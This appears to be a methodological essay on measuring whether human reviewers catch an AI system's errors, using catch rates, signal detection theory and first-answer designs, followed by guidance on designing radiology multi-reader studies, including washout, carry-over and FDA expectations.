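# Measuring whether human reviewers catch AI errors

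## Measures that separate catching errors from agreeing with the system

Every measure below uses the same invented example. Reviewers see an AI system's answer to each of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and accept or reject it. Each case also has a reference standard, which is the best available answer, determined without looking at the AI's or the reviewers' answers. By that standard, the AI is right on 900 cases and wrong on 100. Similar reviewers who work without the AI get 80% right, both on the cases the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. Reviewers who see the AI's answer get 95% right where the AI is right and 25% right where it is wrong.

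The aided reviewers give 855 + 25 = 880 correct answers, or 88%. A study comparing this with the unaided 80% would accurately report a gain of 8 points. But the reviewers miss 75 of the AI's 100 errors, although they would have answered 80 of those 100 cases correctly unaided. They also overrule the AI on 45 cases where it was right. Using the AI's answers without review would have given 900 correct answers, 20 more than with review.

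### Four figures that cannot show deference

Deference here means accepting a wrong answer because the system gave it. Overall accuracy is the most common outcome measure in this field, but it is almost useless for measuring deference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure whether people rely on AI when they should, and 16 of them used the accuracy of the final decision. In the example, where the AI gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, reviewers would score 88% if they caught none of the errors and wrongly changed 20 correct outputs, or if they caught all 100 errors and wrongly changed 120 correct outputs. Any catch rate in between could also produce 88%. Someone who accepted every output without opening a case would score higher, at 90%.

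Agreement with the AI is no better a measure. The example reviewers end up with the AI's answer on 930 cases, so their agreement rate is 93% and their override rate is 7%. Of their 70 overrides, 25 were right and 45 wrong. Someone who reversed the AI on 70 random cases would, on average, correct 7 errors and make 63 correct outputs wrong, for an accuracy of 84.4%. Someone who reversed the AI on 70 of its real errors would reach 97%. A manager who uses the override rate to check that reviewers are paying attention would see 7% in all three cases.

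How much reviewers say they trust the system is also an imperfect guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its recommendations more, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and stated reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even if the correlation were perfect, stated reliance would predict only how often people follow the AI, not whether they follow it when it is wrong.

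A measure labelled "appropriate" can still mix up catching errors with agreeing with the system. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people use AI advice, and counted a response as appropriate if the person followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

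### Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right

The remedy is to score wrong and correct AI outputs separately. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, here 25 of 100, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or makes wrong, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Neither rate is enough alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 reported over-reliance (accepting wrong advice), and only eight reported under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

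A reviewer who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question also gets the case right. When the task is to write a paragraph or choose among five diagnoses, a reviewer can replace the AI's mistake with a different one, so investigators have to report the catch rate and the accuracy of the final answer separately.

The kind of error matters too. A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting an AI finding that is not there, and an omission error by missing a finding because the AI did not flag it. Suppose 60 of the AI's 100 errors were false alarms and 40 were misses. Reviewers who caught 24 of the false alarms and one of the misses would have the same 25% catch rate, even though they failed to catch 39 of the 40 misses.

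To learn what the AI did to the reviewers, one needs the unaided baseline, meaning how well the same kind of reviewer does on the same cases without it. Subtracting gives two effects:

- wrong-advice effect: 25 − 80 = −55 points
- right-advice effect: 95 − 80 = +15 points

The overall gain is the average of these two changes, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs: 0.1 × (−55) + 0.9 × 15 = −5.5 + 13.5 = +8. The 8-point gain therefore combines a 55-point loss on 10% of cases with a 15-point gain on the other 90%.

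The weights in that sum depend only on how often the AI errs. If the reviewers behave exactly as before but the AI errs on 1% of cases, the overall gain rises to 14.3 points. At an error rate of about 21%, the gain vanishes. In a test set where investigators have made half of the AI's outputs wrong, the same reviewers show a loss of 20 points. An overall figure from such an enriched test is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work, but the two separate effects can carry over to the extent that reviewers behave alike in both settings. As the AI becomes more accurate, even strong deference has less effect on overall accuracy, so a study that measures only overall accuracy will detect less of it.

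*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong. The experiment sent people 122 items on which the AI had low confidence; the AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Showing participants the model's two leading candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the change was +5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper calls this asymmetry overreliance. That seems too strong, because an effect near zero on the items the model got wrong means that people gained nothing from the help there. Only a negative effect would show that the help had led them away from answers they would have got right.

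People who run a reviewing operation often need to know how many errors get past review. With N outputs, an AI error rate e and a catch rate c, the expected number of missed errors is N × e × (1 − c), which in the example is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 75. This count is useful for planning but is a poor measure of reviewers, because it can fall even as they get worse. If a new version of the AI errs on 2% of cases, and the reviewers become complacent and catch only 5% of its errors, the expected number of missed errors drops to 19, although human review now stops almost none of them. The count also treats every error alike, so a serious application would compute it separately for each grade of harm.

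### Discrimination and willingness to reject

Suppose the organisation now warns its reviewers that the AI makes mistakes, and the catch rate rises from 25% to 60%. The reviewers may have become better at detecting errors, or they may only have become more willing to report them. Signal detection theory, which developed from the problem of picking a faint signal out of noise, can separate these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for human oversight generally. The paper distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, from response bias, which is how inclined they are to report an error on given evidence.

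In the model, every AI output seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree. For correct outputs, these impressions form a bell curve. For wrong outputs, they form a second bell curve of the same width, centered higher on the scale, and the two overlap. The reviewer picks a threshold and rejects every output above it. The share of wrong outputs above the threshold is the hit rate H, which in assisted review is the catch rate. The share of correct outputs above it is the false alarm rate F, which is the false rejection rate.

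H and F determine both the distance between the curves and the reviewer's threshold. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.25) is −0.67. The distance between the two curves, written d′ ("d-prime"), is z(H) − z(F). When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The threshold, or criterion, is −(z(H) + z(F))/2, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a high criterion rejects an output only on strong evidence.

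| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, H | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| False rejection rate, F | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| z(H) | −0.67 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −1.64 | −0.67 |
| d′ | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Criterion | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| Errors caught, of 100 | 25 | 60 |
| Correct outputs spoiled, of 900 | 45 | 225 |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 73.5% |

The warning made reviewers much more willing to reject outputs (their threshold) but no better at telling errors from correct outputs (their discrimination). They catch 35 more errors but wrongly reject 180 more correct outputs, about five for each extra catch, and their overall accuracy is now lower than if they had never seen the AI. Most people would still accept that trade if a rejection only sends the output to a second reader and a missed error kills someone. But the catch rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers got better at recognizing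 errors or just rejected more outputs.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result that the best criterion depends on how common signals are and how good or bad each outcome is. In the example, errors occur in 10% of outputs and d′ is 0.97. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer who wants to maximise accuracy should set the criterion at about 2.3. At that point the reviewer catches about 4 of the 100 errors and spoils about 3 of the 900 correct outputs. A reviewer with middling discrimination who faces a fairly good AI therefore scores highest by deferring to it almost completely. The reviewers after the warning behave as if a missed error were about seven times as bad as a spoiled output. A reviewer who aims only for accuracy has good reason to stop looking for errors, so an organisation that wants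 them caught has to say how much a missed error matters.

It is therefore reasonable for reviewers to lean somewhat towards the AI's answer. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with an alerting system does best by using a lower threshold for calling something a signal when the system has raised an alert than when it has not. This policy produces a negative wrong-advice effect when the system is wrong, so the effect by itself does not show that the reviewer was careless.

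Researchers have already used the method in experiments on checking AI output. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information an AI had extracted. One experiment varied what participants learned before the task and the other varied how the screen presented the material. Both changes affected how well people detected errors.

Signal detection needs only a count of rejections among wrong outputs and another among correct ones, but it relies on assumptions. A single pair of H and F is not enough to test whether the two bell curves have the same width, and if they do not, a shift of threshold can look like a change in d′. At a catch rate of exactly 0 or 100%, which is common when a reviewer sees only a few AI errors, z is infinite and the analyst must apply a correction. Langer and colleagues extend the account from inaccurate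 outputs to unfair ones, where an investigator must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which rejections were hits.

### What the reviewer thought first

None of the measures so far requires knowing what a reviewer would have said about a particular case without the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this is a serious limitation. A reviewer who ends with the AI's wrong answer may have abandoned a right one because of the AI, or may have been wrong from the start. The paper's method is to record the reviewer's first answer, show them the AI's, and then let them revise.

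Suppose the reviewers in the example had given first answers with their usual 80% accuracy, and none had changed an answer that matched the AI's. The 1,000 cases would then divide as follows.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Cases | Name given by Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | 55 | incorrect AI reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 25 | correct self-reliance |
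| wrong | right | right | 135 | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 45 | incorrect self-reliance |
| right | right | right | 720 | left out |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 20 | left out |

The 55 cases in the top row are correct-to-wrong switches, the most direct evidence of deference that a study can record. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for these switches. Raees and Papangelis describe an older usage that counts any acceptance of a wrong answer, which would give 75 cases in this example. Rates of "over-reliance" are therefore comparable across studies only if the studies use the same definition. A study with separate aided and unaided groups cannot count switches. It can measure only the net loss of 55, and the true number of correct-to-wrong switches may be higher if some wrong first answers became right.

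Schemmer and colleagues build two ratios from the first four rows of the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice, or 25 / (25 + 55) = 31%. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, or 135 / (135 + 45) = 75%. They leave out cases where the first answer and the AI agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or kept their own view. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same two ratios alongside a cruder one, the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements that end with the person adopting the AI's answer. In the example that is 190 of 260, or 73%. It has the same defect as the override rate, since it mixes 135 good switches with 55 bad ones.

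Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows that the ratios are useful but have to be read together. Two hundred people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with reviews chosen so that the AI was right on half. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. With the influential words highlighted, they were 69% and 39%. The rise in AI reliance was on the border of significance (p = 0.05), and the fall in self-reliance was well within chance. The 72% alone doesn't show that people could tell when the advice was wrong, though Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that they could to a high degree. People in the group without explanations appear to have seldom changed their first answer, and to have done so about as often when the advice was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%). Applying the signal detection formula to the group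 averages gives a d′ of roughly 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them, so the explanations may have helped a little, from a starting point of almost no discrimination.

The exclusions can also hide missed errors. Suppose reviewers share the AI's weaknesses, and their first answers are right on only 10 of the 100 cases it gets wrong. If they keep all 10 of those answers, their relative self-reliance is 100%, yet 90 errors go through. Safety assessments therefore need to report the catch rate as well. The ratios also rest on few cases, 80 out of 1,000 in the example, so estimating them precisely takes a large study. Asking for a first answer also changes the reviewers' task, since it is one way designers propose to reduce deference. A study of this kind therefore measures how reviewers behave after they have committed to an answer.

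### Benchmarks from decision theory

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to scoring reliance case by case. They find it odd to call a decision to follow the AI a mistake if that was the better bet and the AI happened to be wrong. They also note a contradiction in the literature. When a human-AI pair does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, the human would seem to have followed the AI too little, yet researchers often find that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's wrong answers.

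They propose comparing people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who faces the same choice between the person's first answer and the AI's. The baseline is the best score the decision-maker could get by always choosing the AI's answer or always choosing the person's, which is 90% in the example. The benchmark is the score the decision-maker could get by looking at each case and choosing the answer more likely to be right. If the cases held enough information to settle every disagreement correctly, the benchmark would be 98%, because both answers are wrong on 20 cases. Combining the person's and the AI's answers could therefore add at most 8 points to the baseline.

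The shortfall from 98% to 88% has two parts. The example reviewers went with the AI in 73% of disagreements. A rational decision-maker forced to follow it that often would accept all 180 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones, and would score 97%. The drop from 98% to 97% is reliance loss, the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The drop from 97% to the observed 88% is discrimination loss, the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 8 points available. These reviewers rely on the AI about as often as they should, so training that made them more sceptical across the board would not help them judge when to follow it.

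Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they re-analysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original investigators had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more than the rational level, but this reduced their performance very little, and nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. In a second re-analysed experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their first answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together. Investigators can calculate this potential gain from pilot data before paying for the main study.

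The framework requires the first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and the truth for every decision, as well as a payoff rule that puts a value on each outcome. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is a different text, because each occurs too rarely for anyone to learn from the data how often the AI is right on cases like it. A benchmark fitted to the results relies on hindsight. Guo and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound and obtain a lower one by grouping similar cases and testing the groups on held-out data. My 98% above would be such an upper bound.

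If the cases gave no clue about which answer was right, the benchmark would be 90% and a reviewer could add nothing. The true ceiling for any real set of cases is somewhere between 90% and the upper bound, so researchers who treat the upper bound as achievable will blame reviewers for missing errors that nobody could have caught.

### Two criteria of success

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested physicians on heart sounds with a failing AI. Their paper, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, offers two alternative criteria for effective review. Either the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the unaided person. The example reviewers meet the second criterion (88% with the AI against 80% unaided) but not the first (88% against 90% for the AI alone).

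Reviewers improve on the AI alone only if the errors they catch outnumber the correct outputs they spoil. This means the ratio of their catch rate to their false rejection rate must exceed (1 − e)/e, where e is the AI's error rate. If the AI errs on 10% of cases, the ratio must exceed 9, and the example reviewers' ratio is 5. If it errs on 1%, the ratio must exceed 99, so reviewers who caught 60% of errors would have to spoil less than about 0.6% of correct outputs. These thresholds assume that an escaped AI error and a spoiled output do equal harm. At the 10% error rate, the example reviewers are worth having if an escaped error does more than 1.8 times the harm of a spoiled output.

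The second criterion suits settings where law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to the AI, but it is a weak test of whether reviewers catch errors. The person who accepts everything passes it with 90%. The criterion is far harder to meet when applied only to the cases the AI gets wrong, and the example reviewers then miss it by 55 points.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. On average, human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

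One study in that collection used an AI with 73% accuracy on three tasks, and the results on two of them were very different. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. The bird result proves that people caught errors. They got 90 of every 100 cases right, and the AI was right on only 73, so at least 17 of their correct answers came from the 27 cases the AI got wrong. Their accuracy on those cases was therefore 63% or more. On the hotel reviews, people could have scored 69% without catching any of the AI's errors.

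These studies mostly predate generative AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and extract experiments with generative AI, and pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The gain over people alone was 0.53, and the loss against the better of people or AI alone was −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments. Only 171 of the effects included a measurement of the AI working alone, so more than nine in ten can't be used to test the first criterion. Results also varied widely between experiments, and neither pooled analysis separates the cases the AI got right from the cases it got wrong.

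Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that the experiments are partly to blame. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The human–AI combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone without this feedback (g = −0.17) and better with it (g = 0.12), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (−0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it). None of the studies experimentally varied feedback, so something else about the few that provided it may explain the difference.

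## How reader studies arrange arms, reading order and washout

Any error in the unaided baseline carries over into the measured effect of wrong advice. Radiology researchers have long measured both aided and unaided accuracy, usually with a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, in which several clinicians, called readers, judge a shared set of cases with and without an aid. The analysis accounts for the chance that other readers or cases would have given a different result.

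### An MRMC study from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to test an AI that marks suspicious areas on screening mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether such products can be sold, describes how to run the study in its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). The investigators start with a protocol that fixes the hypothesis, outcome measures, numbers of readers and cases, and statistical analysis.

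Next, investigators choose cases. About seven in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, so 200 consecutive mammograms would contain only one or two cancers. Investigators therefore usually collect old cases and include a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. The FDA accepts this enrichment, as well as a "stress test" with unusually difficult cases. The cases should not include any that the developers used to build the AI.

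Each case needs a reference standard, such as a biopsy, a follow-up examination or the verdict of a panel. The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* covers one study that relied on a single senior person, twelve that used group consensus, and others that used tissue or clinical diagnoses made at the time. The FDA advises that panel members should not also be readers in the study. They should not see the AI's output either, because some of its errors may then end up in the reference standard, and readers who reject those errors will be marked wrong.

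The readers should resemble the people who will use the product, and a few colleagues from one clinic may not. They practise with the AI and the rating scale on cases outside the test set, then read the test cases with and without the AI, in an order randomised for each reader. For each case, they decide whether to recall the patient and rate how suspicious the case looks. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, recommends written instructions explaining that the study is not evaluating the clinician and that the ratings are for ranking cases, not stating probabilities.

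The recall decisions give sensitivity (the share of diseased cases recalled) and specificity (the share of healthy cases not recalled). The ratings give a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every rating threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a reader rates a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

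The protocol has to include scoring rules, such as whether a reader's mark two centimetres from the tumour counts as finding it. The analysts then average the scores across readers, subtract the unaided result from the aided one, and compute a confidence interval that accounts for variation among both readers and cases.

### Who reads which cases, and when

Investigators can arrange the aided and unaided readings in several ways.

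| Arrangement | Procedure | Same in both conditions | What can distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover with washout | Readers read each case twice, in sessions weeks apart | Readers and cases | Memory, practice, lessons learned from the AI |
| Sequential | Readers answer unaided, then see the AI's output and answer again | Readers, cases and sitting | Extra time, and the effect of having already answered |
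| Parallel groups | One group reads with the AI and another without | Cases | Differences in skill between the groups |
| Split-plot | Each group of readers reads only its own share of the cases, in both conditions | Readers and cases within each group | The same as for a crossover or sequential study |

A study is fully crossed if every reader reads every case in every condition. The FDA notes that this gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, but with 200 cases and two conditions, each reader does 400 readings. A split-plot design reduces the number of readings per reader. Gallas describes VIPER, a comparison of film and digital mammography in which 20 readers worked in four groups of five. Each group read its own cases in both formats, in sessions at least 27 days apart.

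The choice between crossover and sequential reading should depend on how clinicians will use the product. The FDA suggests a crossover design if the AI's marks are on screen from the start, and a sequential design if the clinician is supposed to finish an ordinary reading before seeing them.

Sequential reading is better suited to studying deference because it records correct-to-wrong switches directly. A crossover also produces two answers from each reader on each case, but they can differ for reasons unrelated to the AI. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had five expert readers read the same mammograms twice under identical conditions. Agreement between the two readings was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Someone who counted switches in a crossover would therefore mistake much ordinary inconsistency for deference, unless the study included a second unaided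 reading to show how much to expect.

In sequential reading, the aided answer comes after a second look at the case, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra time. Readers who know that help is coming may also put less effort into the first answer. The FDA worries that this makes the AI seem more useful than it is. A careless first reading also lowers unaided accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong, which makes deference to the AI seem smaller. The FDA suggests withholding the AI on a random fraction of cases and letting readers find out which ones only after they have given their first answer. Each reader gets a different random selection, so at least one reader still sees each case with the AI's help.

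Even with that remedy, the results of a sequential study may not apply to a workplace where the AI's answer appears first.

Parallel groups avoid all these problems because the unaided readers never see the AI. But the two groups may differ in skill by chance, and with a dozen readers that difference can be as large as the effect under study. Gallas's simulations show that studies with different readers in each condition need more readers, cases and readings.

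### What readers remember

In a crossover, a reader who recognises a case in the second session may repeat the earlier answer or recall what the AI marked. The washout is the gap between sessions meant to let this memory fade. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and asks for supporting data for a different gap.

Direct evidence suggests that readers remember medical images poorly. In *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge* (2013), readers distinguished chest images they had seen from new ones with only 60.7% accuracy, and warning them that they would face a memory test did not help. *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations* (2011) found that readers more accurately recognised images with striking abnormalities or many incidental ones, and advised leaving images with obvious incidental abnormalities out of reader studies.

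*Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviews the evidence on how the gap between readings affects memory. With gaps of a few minutes to a few days, readers recognised images slightly better than chance. After 50 days, they had no conscious memory of them. In experiments with non-medical pictures, recognition dropped sharply over the first month, though people may still remember after a year what they remembered at the end of that month. A four-week washout therefore looks like a sensible minimum, but that figure is interpolated between gaps of a few days and one of 50 days.

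Recognising an image may not matter much. *Consistency of response and image recognition pulmonary nodules* tested whether radiologists were more consistent in reading images they recognised. Five of six analyses found no significant relationship, and the sixth was borderline (p = 0.04). But these experiments concerned memory for images, and a high-confidence AI mark in an obviously wrong place could be more memorable than the image itself.

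Practice is looser than the FDA's advice. Haygood and colleagues examined 110 published imaging experiments and found 68 in which memory could bias the results or the design was unclear. The median gap between readings was 14 days. Of the 52 experiments that reported whether they left a gap, 19 left four weeks or more. Investigators still disagree widely on how long the gap should be. *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy*, a comparison of monitors, used one week, while *Bringing light to the reading room*, a study of room lighting, used more than six months.

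### What washout leaves behind

After a month's break, a reader may have forgotten a case but will still remember what they learned about the AI. A reader who found in the first session that the AI is good at spotting tiny calcifications may look for them more carefully when later reading alone, or may have stopped looking for them. Statisticians call this effect of one condition on the next carry-over.

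Varying the order does not remove it. In the earlier example, readers' accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong was 80% unaided and 25% aided, so the true wrong-advice effect is −55 points. Suppose practice adds 4 points to everyone's accuracy in the second period, and readers who started with the AI have lost some of their habit of searching, which lowers their accuracy by 10 points when they later read alone.

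| Order | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, then aided | 80% | 25 + 4 = 29% |
| Aided, then unaided | 25% | 80 + 4 − 10 = 74% |

Average unaided accuracy is 77% and average aided accuracy is 27%, so the study reports an effect of −50 points. Practice raised both averages by 2 points and cancelled out. The carry-over affected only the unaided average, and half of it ended up in the result. The study therefore understates deference precisely because the AI has already weakened the readers. If the AI had instead taught them something worth 10 points, the study would have reported −60 and overstated it. In general:

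estimated effect = true effect + (carry-over into aided reading − carry-over into unaided reading) / 2

The first period alone gives the right answer, 25 − 80 = −55, because nobody had yet worked in the other condition. But it compares different people, so it is as imprecise as a parallel-group study. Analysts can also check for carry-over by adding up each row. The sums are 109 and 99, and the difference of 10 is the carry-over. A less skilled second group would produce the same difference, though, so this check is weak when there are few readers.

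How the order varies also matters. In the crossover that the FDA describes, each reader reads half the cases unaided and half aided in the first session, then swaps. This cancels out differences between sessions, but every reader uses the AI in the first session, so at least half of all unaided readings come after the reader has used it. *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases*, a test of software that highlights changes between two scans, used a different scheme. Nine observers read all the cases without the software and then, more than 30 days later, with it. Nine others did the reverse. This scheme is better for measuring deference because half of the unaided readings came from people who had not yet used the software in the study.

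There is little evidence on how long such learning lasts. In *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, radiologists graded CT images produced with a new algorithm, and their dislike of the images from one setting grew as the reviews went on. The investigators could not demonstrate any learning effect over weeks or months. Attitudes to a system can therefore shift during a study, but it is unclear whether the shift persists through a washout.

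The simplest protection is to have everyone read unaided first. The AI then can't influence the baseline, but the measured effect of the AI also includes the effect of practice. In the table above, this order would give 29 − 80 = −51. Analysts can measure the practice effect by having a small extra group read unaided twice, and then subtract it. Soh and colleagues tested five readers twice and found almost the same scores in each session, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 82%, so the correction may be small for experts.

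### What the FDA asks for

The 2022 guidance is not binding. It covers products that mark possible abnormalities on radiology images, but not those that offer a diagnosis or sort urgent cases. The underlying regulation does require evidence that such a product improves readers' performance. MRMC studies usually provide this evidence, although the American College of Radiology (ACR) points out that the regulations do not explicitly require them.

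The FDA recommends comparing aided reading with ordinary unaided reading. It also recommends including an ROC measure such as the AUC in the primary analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary outcomes. It asks for results broken down by features such as lesion type, size and location, and scanner make. These subgroups need not be large enough for statistical significance unless the company makes a specific claim about them.

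An appendix lists six biases that can affect reader studies done on old cases.

| Bias | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Selection | The cases or readers do not represent the target population |
| Spectrum | Important kinds of case or reader are missing |
| Imperfect reference standard | The standard misclassifies some cases |
| Verification | The analysis includes only cases whose true status someone has established |
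| Reading order | Memory of a case from one condition affects its reading in the other |
| Context | The disease is much more or less common in the test than in practice, and readers adjust |

The appendix also warns that readers may behave differently because they know their answers will not affect a patient. The FDA presents the list as incomplete. It does not include automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of searching for evidence oneself.

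Newer FDA documents go somewhat further. In January 2025 the agency issued *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance on AI devices in general. It includes advice on when the joint performance of human and device should affect the study design, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes the proposed evaluation as benchmark tests of the device followed by clinical confirmation.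 Deference would have to be measured at the clinical stage, because the benchmark tests cannot measure it.

The FDA does not assume that clinicians will catch an AI's mistakes. In April 2026 it refused a petition to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the petition claimed radiologists readily detect changes in such products by looking at the images. The FDA replied that the patient's true condition may not be known before the AI's output leads to a misdiagnosis. In screening mammography, for instance, a physician often needs a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one.

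### How a sound study can miss deference

A company could follow all of the 2022 guidance and still learn nothing about whether readers defer to wrong output. In a hypothetical study of 100 cancers and 100 healthy cases, the AI is right on 90 of each. If readers behave as in the earlier example, their sensitivity and specificity both rise from 80% to 88% with the AI, and the AUC almost certainly rises too. But of the ten cancers the AI misses, readers find eight on their own and only two or three with the AI.

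Sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't reveal the problem because they measure how well readers tell diseased cases from healthy ones. The d′ in the previous section measures how well readers tell wrong AI outputs from correct ones. A reader who copies a very accurate AI will therefore have an excellent AUC but a d′ of zero.

An analyst could still divide the results by AI correctness afterwards, but would have few AI errors to analyze. The example study has 20, ten of each kind. The FDA also recommends against enriching the test set according to how the AI performed on the cases. That is good advice for estimating average benefit, because a company could otherwise pick cases that suit its product, but it leaves the number of AI errors to chance.

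Confident errors are rarer still. A well-calibrated AI is wrong on one in 20 of the cases where it reports 95% confidence, so a study with 100 such cases will contain about five confident errors. Unaided readers will also get some of these five wrong, and those cases cannot show that a reader gave up a right answer because of the AI.

Finally, readers know they are in a study. If they suspect it is testing their vigilance, they may check the AI's marks more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift.

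### Building AI errors into the design

Investigators can decide in advance how many AI outputs will be wrong, and in what way. They can run the AI on a large archive and sample its real errors, or plant errors by altering its output. Real errors are more natural but tend to fall on difficult cases, so an unaided reading of the same cases is essential.

Planted errors make the comparison cleaner because researchers can show the same case with correct advice to some readers and wrong advice to others. A study with three groups of readers and three sets of cases could be laid out as follows.

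| | Case set 1 | Case set 2 | Case set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader group A | Unaided | Right advice | Wrong advice |
| Reader group B | Wrong advice | Unaided | Right advice |
| Reader group C | Right advice | Wrong advice | Unaided |

A different group of readers reads each case in each of the three conditions, so no reader sees a case twice and the study needs no washout. Differences in skill between the groups cancel because each group contributes equally to every condition. Using the AI could still affect how readers judge later cases, and having every group read its unaided set first would protect the baseline from this effect.

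Half of the advice in this layout is wrong, and readers would soon notice. Investigators can lower the error rate by adding cases with correct advice. If each set contains 20 cases, a reader sees 20 wrong outputs and 20 correct ones, and needs another 160 correct ones to bring the error rate down to 10%. Each person must then complete 220 readings, including the unaided set, to provide 20 responses to wrong advice.

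The protocol should name the wrong-advice effect as a primary outcome, define what counts as an AI error, and state how large a loss would count as failure. Otherwise analysts could choose a convenient definition of error after seeing the results. The protocol should also list the false rejection rate alongside the wrong-advice effect. A company that also needs to estimate average benefit for the FDA can use a separate, representative set of cases.

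### Readers in the laboratory and in the clinic

Even a well-designed reader study measures how readers behave in a test, which may differ from how they behave in the clinic. Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others none of them had read there. On average, the radiologists' original clinical decisions were significantly better than their laboratory ones (P = 0.035), and performance varied less between radiologists in the clinic.

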